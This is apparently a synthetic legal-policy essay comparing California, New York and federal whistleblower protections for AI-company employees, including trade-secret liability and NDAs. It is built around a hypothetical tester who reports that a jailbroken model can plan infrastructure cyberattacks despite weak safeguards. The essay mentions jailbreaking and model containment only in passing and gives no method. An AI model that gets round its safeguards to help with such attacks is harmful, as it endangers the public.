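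An example adapted from *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) shows how the measures differ. A developer's safety tests find that a new model, once jailbroken, can plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure and cost tens of millions of dollars. The company adds safeguards that its staff think anyone could get around, and releases the model. In the original example the company also lies about the tests, which might be illegal. In this version it keeps quiet, and Ruth, who ran the tests, wants to give the test report to the government in confidence. She can report a serious danger but probably not a violation of law.

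### California's two statutes

SB 53 added whistleblower protections to California's Labor Code as sections 1107 to 1107.2. They protect a "covered employee", meaning one who is responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Ruth qualifies, but a sales engineer who happened to read her report probably does not.

Under SB 53, a covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the law's transparency rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The catastrophic threshold applies to reports of danger but not to reports that the developer broke SB 53. Sayidali, Ganz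 and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, write that SB 53 protects safety disclosures only above that threshold, which is true only of reports of danger.

Commentary from early 2025 often describes a draft that set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people, instead of the 50 in the enacted law, and also protected contractors and unpaid advisers. Damage of tens of millions of dollars is far below the law's alternative threshold of $1 billion, so Ruth would have to argue that an attack on infrastructure could seriously injure more than 50 people, for example by cutting power to hospitals. That is plausible, but whether the law protected her job would depend on a casualty estimate.

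SB 53 strongly limits NDAs. A frontier developer may not make, adopt, enforce or enter into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making these reports. The older general statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, bars only a "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents employees from reporting, so SB 53 also bars frontier developers from using contracts to prevent covered employees from making disclosures that section 1102.5 protects.

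Section 1102.5 does not help Ruth in this example, because it protects only reports of violations. Its trade-secret exception could also hurt employees who do report violations, because the section does not apply to "actions by employers against employees who violate" the confidentiality of trade secret information. If Ruth reported false advertising to the attorney general, the company could say that it fired her for disclosing the secrets in her report. Her best reply is that a disclosure that federal law immunizes does not violate the secret's confidentiality. If a judge accepts that argument, section 1833(b) indirectly protects her job too. Otherwise, the exception could remove most of section 1102.5's value at a company where nearly every important document contains a trade secret.

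SB 53's own protections have no matching exception for trade secrets, so a covered employee who reports a catastrophic risk can keep her protection from retaliation even if her report contains them. But SB 53 does not bar the company from suing her for misappropriation.

California law may protect her from the state version of that claim. Section 47(b) of the Civil Code bars most civil claims over statements meant to prompt an official investigation. The state's trade-secret act withdraws this privilege for deliberate disclosures to competitors, which implies that the privilege can cover trade secrets disclosed to officials. But a company could also sue under the DTSA, and California cannot grant immunity from a federal claim, so only Congress can fully remove Ruth's liability.

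### New York

New York Labor Law section 740 fits Ruth's report better. Since January 2022 it has protected workers who disclose to a supervisor or a public body an activity that they reasonably believe "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The activity need not be illegal, and the statute sets no minimum number of casualties. It also covers former employees and many independent contractors. "Public body" includes legislatures as well as agencies.

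An employee must make a good-faith effort to tell her employer about the problem and give it a reasonable chance to fix it before she goes to a public body. She can skip this step if she reasonably believes that the danger is imminent and serious, that her supervisor would destroy evidence, or that the supervisor already knows and will not act. Ruth could probably rely on the last exception, because the company read her results and released the model anyway.

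Sayidali and colleagues treat New York as the only state that protects reports of danger as well as reports of violations, but Illinois does too. Neither state's statute expressly voids NDAs or mentions trade-secret liability. A New York judge may have slightly more room to help Ruth on the state claim, because New York's trade-secret law comes from judges' decisions. A judge who applies a public-policy exception could treat section 740 as evidence of the state's policy, but the federal claim would remain.

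### Federal contractors

Under 41 U.S.C. 4712, a company that holds a federal contract or grant may not punish an employee for disclosing what she reasonably believes is evidence of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A parallel statute, 10 U.S.C. 4701, covers contractors of the Department of Defense and NASA. Several leading AI developers sell to federal agencies, so these statutes may already protect many employees who worry about dangerous but lawful models.

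The permitted recipients include members of Congress, inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office, law enforcement agencies, and the federal employees who manage the contract, but not Ruth's lawyer. The wording does not require the danger to be related to the contract, although an employer would probably argue that a statute on contractors should not cover a consumer product that no agency bought.

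No agreement can waive the rights under section 4712. Federal contracting rules also bar contractors from requiring confidentiality agreements that stop staff from reporting waste, fraud or abuse to investigators, but those rules do not mention reports of danger. Section 4712 does not remove liability for misappropriation.

On 21 May 2026 the Senate passed S. 4631, a bill to expand both contractor statutes, by unanimous consent. The text in congress.wiki's *Record* (2026) would keep the existing protection for reporting danger and add protection for people who refuse an order that would require them to break a law related to the contract. It would also protect contractors and subcontractors themselves, which could help a testing firm that reports danger under its own name, if the firm holds a federal contract or works under one. The bill has no clause on trade secrets. To become law, it still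 needs House passage and the president's signature.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Grassley introduced S. 1792, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, on 15 May 2025 with Senator Coons and four others, and the Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (U.S. Senate (2025)). The bill had not advanced further as of June 2026, according to wtfvote.us' bill tracker page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced a companion bill in the House.

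The text, in the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, protects current and former employees and independent contractors who give information to a regulatory or law enforcement agency, a member of Congress, or somebody inside the company with authority to act. The information must concern what the worker reasonably believes is one of these:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI
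- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
- a security lapse that could let somebody steal state-of-the-art AI technology

A worker who wins gets her job back with double back pay and her legal costs. She first files a complaint with the Department of Labor and can go to federal court if the department has not decided within 180 days.

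The middle item would cover Ruth's report, but the phrase "failure to appropriately respond" complicates this. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the phrase is new to federal whistleblower law and forces the worker to prove both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response. The analysis comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank. It somewhat overstates the burden, because a worker only has to reasonably believe that the company failed to respond appropriately. But it is right that the phrase creates uncertainty. The company in the example did respond, with safeguards that its own staff thought were weak, and it would argue that this was appropriate. An engineer who reports a danger on the day she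 finds it may also be too early, because the company has not yet had a chance to respond.

Limiting the first item to federal law creates a different problem. Suppose a developer breaks a promise in its published safety framework, contrary to SB 53. Section 1833(b) gives an engineer immunity for reporting that, because it also covers violations of state law. S. 1792 would not protect her job unless the same conduct broke a federal law or involved a danger that the company had ignored. Gitau and colleagues recommend adding violations of state AI laws and note that state regulation is moving faster than federal law.

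#### Would it let workers share trade secrets?

The bill forbids employers to "discharge, demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist, harass" or otherwise discriminate against a worker in the terms of her work or her treatment afterwards. It never mentions trade secrets, and it does not amend section 1833 or the definition of misappropriation. Some of its supporters describe it as allowing whistleblowers to share trade secrets with oversight bodies, but the text does not support that. The sponsors' announcement, Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), refers to "employment protections".

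The claim is partly right, since under the bill an employer could not fire a worker for a protected report merely because it contained a trade secret. But the bill protects a worker only from retaliation for a "lawful act" in providing information. Ruth's employer would argue that giving a trade secret to an agency without permission is misappropriation, that section 1833(b) does not excuse it because she suspected no violation, and that her act was therefore not lawful. If that argument succeeded, she would have neither the immunity nor the bill's job protection.

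A judge should hesitate to accept this argument. Reports of danger at AI companies will often contain trade secrets, so the employer's reading would leave the danger ground protecting little. The bill's phrase also comes from 18 U.S.C. 1514A, the securities-fraud statute. In *Vannoy v. Celanese* (2011), a case under that statute, the Labor Department's appeals board ordered a hearing for an employee who had copied confidential company files, and did not treat the copying as automatically unprotected. But a worried engineer wants to avoid a hearing. Congress could remove the doubt by adding one sentence stating that a disclosure is not unlawful merely because it contains a trade secret.

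#### Would it void NDAs?

The bill's rights and remedies "may not be waived or altered by any contract". Bullock and Arnold believe this clearly resolves the NDA problem, and Gitau and colleagues read it as preventing an employer from enforcing an NDA against a worker who has made a protected disclosure.

The wording is less direct than SB 53's. An NDA forbids the disclosure without asking Ruth to give up her right to be free from retaliation, and the company would be suing her for breach of contract. She could answer that a lawsuit over a protected report is a form of harassment, and a court might well agree. But many workers will read the NDA and stay silent. Gitau and colleagues therefore propose a rule, modelled on SEC Rule 21F-17, that would make it unlawful to impose or threaten to enforce an agreement that could discourage a protected report.

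### The defence bill and the House proposals

On 24 June 2026 Grassley and Coons filed amendment SA 6115 to the annual defence bill. The Congressional Record (2026) lists it among more than 200 amendments that senators filed that day, all "ordered to lie on the table", which means the amendment is available for a vote, not that the Senate rejected it.

Sayidali and colleagues describe the amendment's protections as nearly identical to those of S. 1792 and consider the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. They also list coverage of contractors as an improvement over S. 1792, although it already covers independent contractors. If the two texts match on the other points, the amendment has the same weaknesses, including the lack of a provision on trade secrets.

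Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. The contents were still open to lobbying in early November, when DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks and utilities wanted to add a provision of their own. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it has not enacted S. 1792 by then, the bill will lapse and a new Congress will have to start again.

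Two House proposals would regulate AI developers more broadly. Representatives Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft in June (Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026)). Its contents page lists a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protections (U.S. House of Representatives, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026)). Sayidali and colleagues give the draft more qualified praise than they give the Grassley proposals. In late August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing for a committee to take up the other proposal, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), in September, with new language on containing AI models after the Hugging Face break-in (Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

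These bills could change which reports section 1833(b) protects, even without a good whistleblower clause. If Congress required developers to contain their models during testing, an engineer who knew that a sandbox was insecure could report a suspected violation of law, and the immunity would apply. But if a federal law displaced SB 53 and imposed weaker duties, some conduct that engineers can report as a violation today would no longer be one.

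The table leaves out these two proposals because their wording was still changing.

| Measure | Protects a report of danger without a violation? | Limits NDAs? | Removes trade-secret liability? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Yes, for catastrophic risks and staff who work on such risks | Yes | No | In force |
| Labor Code 1102.5 (California) | No | Bars company policies; SB 53 adds contracts for covered employees | No, and it has an exception for trade secrets | In force |
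| Labor Law 740 (New York) | Yes | Not expressly | No | In force |
| 41 U.S.C. 4712 (federal contractors) | Yes | Rights cannot be waived | No | In force; the Senate passed an expansion in May 2026 |
| S. 1792 | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately | Rights cannot be waived | No | In committee as of June 2026 |
| Defence-bill amendment SA 6115 | Probably the same as S. 1792 | Probably the same as S. 1792 | No, if it matches S. 1792 | Filed in June 2026 |

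### Can a retaliation law stop the trade-secret suit?

If Ruth's company sues her for going to the government, a law against retaliation is unlikely to stop the suit unless it is baseless. In *Bill Johnson's Restaurants v. NLRB* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the federal labour board could not halt an employer's lawsuit against a worker, even one meant as retaliation, if the suit had a reasonable basis. The Court was protecting the constitutional right to go to court. Section 1833(b) does not cover a report of a danger that breaks no law, so a trade-secret claim over such a report has a reasonable basis.

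Ruth could therefore win one case and lose the other. Suppose her employer fires her and she recovers double back pay of $500,000 under S. 1792. If the company proves that her disclosure caused a $2 million loss, she owes $1.5 million more than she receives. That loss would be hard to prove if the agency kept the file secret, which protects her in practice. But the company can also ask for a reasonable royalty, and she has to pay a lawyer either way.

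### Does job protection make a report of danger immune?

Immunity under section 1833(b) depends on whether the person suspected a violation of law. A retaliation statute makes it illegal to punish her for reporting a danger, but it does not make the danger illegal. The report therefore seems to remain outside the immunity, though Ruth has three arguments that it does not.

S. 1792 would define a failure to respond to a serious AI danger as an "AI violation", but the definition would apply only within the bill, and the bill would not require companies to respond to dangers. If it passed, Ruth could say that she suspected a violation defined in a federal statute, but a company that ignored a danger would have broken no rule. A judge might still accept that an engineer honestly understood "violation" in its ordinary sense, but that would be a generous reading.

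Ruth could also argue that she misappropriated nothing because she had no duty to keep the report secret from the attorney general. SB 53 bars a developer from using a contract to stop her from telling the attorney general about a catastrophic risk. If state law does not let the company impose that duty, she has arguably breached nothing. The company would answer that she acquired the report under a general duty of secrecy and that the federal definition of misappropriation makes no exception for particular recipients. The argument that she had no such duty is probably her best in California, but no court appears to have ruled on it.

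If the company fires her for a disclosure, the firing itself becomes a suspected violation. The immunity should then cover her if she gives the test report to a lawyer or a labour agency to report the firing. It would not protect the earlier disclosure.

The employer's strongest evidence is the history of the two provisions. Grassley co-wrote the immunity in 2016, and Coons was a chief sponsor of the Act that contains it. Both senators therefore knew how to remove trade-secret liability, but they did not do so in S. 1792. A judge could reasonably conclude that the bill leaves section 1833(b) unchanged.

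### Adding danger to section 1833(b)

Congress could fix the gap by adding "or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" after "a suspected violation of law". It would need to make the same change in the passage on retaliation suits, so that someone fired for reporting a danger could use the trade secret in their lawsuit. Adding a reference to national security, like the one in S. 1792, would widen the immunity further.

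#### The case for it

Menell's argument for trusted intermediaries also applies to reports of lawful conduct. A lawyer or official can keep competitors from seeing a report about a lawful but dangerous model, just as they can with a report about fraud. A federal employee who leaks a trade secret commits a crime under 18 U.S.C. 1905, whatever the report was about.

The amendment would also make reports more honest. At present, an engineer worried about a danger has a reason to look for a statute her employer may have broken and build her letter around it. She might then spend two pages on a misleading sentence in an advertisement and one paragraph on the cyberattacks. A plain account of the danger that worried her would be more useful to an agency.

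Congress already protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats, and they do not have to show that anybody in their own industry broke the law. DiMolfetta reports that a stopgap keeps these protections in place until 11 December, and that banks and utilities want the defence bill to extend them through 2035. The parallel with whistleblowers is imperfect, since a company that shares its own information is not disclosing somebody else's secret. But the law does show that Congress will remove liability to get warnings to the government sooner.

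#### The case against it

The standard is vague, at least when applied to AI. Federal courts have interpreted "substantial and specific danger" for decades in cases about government employees. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), which concerned a police chief's warning about reduced patrols, the appeals court considered how likely the harm was, when it might happen and how serious it would be. The harm in Ruth's report would be serious, but its likelihood depends on whether a stranger with bad intentions uses the model, and nobody can say when that might happen. Bullock and Arnold expect that S. 1792, which uses the same phrase, would probably not protect reports of highly speculative future harms, and some of the most serious harms people fear from AI are speculative.

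The word "suspected" makes this harder. Section 1833(b) has no reasonableness test, which causes little trouble as long as a person must suspect a violation of some law. If the immunity also covered suspected dangers, a researcher who sincerely believes that all frontier AI development threatens humanity could send an agency the company's entire training code and claim immunity. Requiring a reasonable belief, as S. 1792 and New York's statute both do, would exclude most such cases, as would covering only information reasonably needed to explain the danger.

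Companies will also worry about poaching. Bullock and Arnold, who support S. 1792, warn that an overly broad law could let disgruntled employees "steal from their former employers with impunity" and pass secrets to competitors. Section 1833(b) already limits this risk, because a disclosure to a competitor is not a confidential disclosure to an official or an attorney. But an engineer who copied files for a new employer could still use a report as a cover story. She can try this today, but she has to name a law she suspects was broken. If reports of danger were also protected, the cover story would be easier to invent. Judges would then have more reason to let trade-secret cases continue into discovery, which would also hurt honest whistleblowers.

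The most serious objection to the amendment is that the information itself may be dangerous. A report on how testers got a model to plan cyberattacks or help with a pathogen may contain instructions that a malicious person could follow. Section 1833(b) already lets a person who suspects a violation send such a report to any government official, including a local one, or to any attorney, and it does not require the recipient to have secure computers. A leak would harm the public as well as the company. The amendment would increase the number of these files in circulation without creating a new kind of risk, but danger reports are more likely than fraud reports to contain dangerous details.

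#### A narrower version

Congress could limit reports of danger to a short list of recipients, such as congressional committees and one or two federal agencies with technical staff and secure systems. It could keep the attorney clause, since a lawyer can usually advise on a danger without seeing the prompts that produce it. It could also require whistleblowers to reasonably believe that the danger they report exists.

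Every limit adds a condition the whistleblower could get wrong, and the 2016 immunity was an improvement partly because she no longer had to find the right agency. A short list of recipients is less of a burden if the notice in her NDA names the office and explains how to reach it. On balance, the narrower version seems better for AI, because a file sent to the wrong recipient could do serious harm, and an engineer who can name a violation would still have the wider choice of recipients.

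### The AIWI and CARMA proposal

Legislators could also put the immunity in an AI statute. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide that AIWI and CARMA published in July, recommends that they "extend immunity from criminal or civil liability with respect to protected disclosures". The guide defines protected disclosures to include reports of dangers to public safety, health and national security, whatever the cause, so the immunity would cover Ruth.

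Ganz and Koch's proposed immunity would be wider than section 1833(b). Its protection from "civil liability" would include claims for breach of contract, conversion and disloyalty, which the existing immunity does not cover. It would apply regardless of motive, which would end disputes over whether a person disclosed a secret "solely" to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It would also cover outside evaluators, and it uses "persons" so that organisations qualify. A testing firm that now risks a suit for reporting under its own name would be protected.

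The recommendation is a single line in a list of additional provisions, and it leaves hard questions to whoever drafts the bill, such as whether to excuse a person who broke into a colleague's account to get the evidence. A sensible draft would cover the disclosure and the ordinary copying needed to make it, and leave hacking to existing law. The guide does say that agencies would need technical expertise and systems that keep both the information and the whistleblower's identity confidential, which partly answers the objection about dangerous knowledge.

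The organisations are less consistent about whether to protect public disclosures. The guide by Ganz and Koch does not recommend it, because it would be unprecedented in the United States. An analysis from the same month by Gitau and colleagues, including Ganz and Koch, proposes protecting public disclosures under S. 1792 when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. The guide's position is safer for trade secrets, because a secret permanently loses its legal protection once it becomes public.

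Gitau and colleagues propose more than a dozen changes to S. 1792, including fines of up to 1 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue, protection for workers on visas and explicit compensation for lost shares. They do not propose immunity from liability, so even if Congress adopted all of those changes, a company could still sue Ruth under the DTSA for sending her report to the government.
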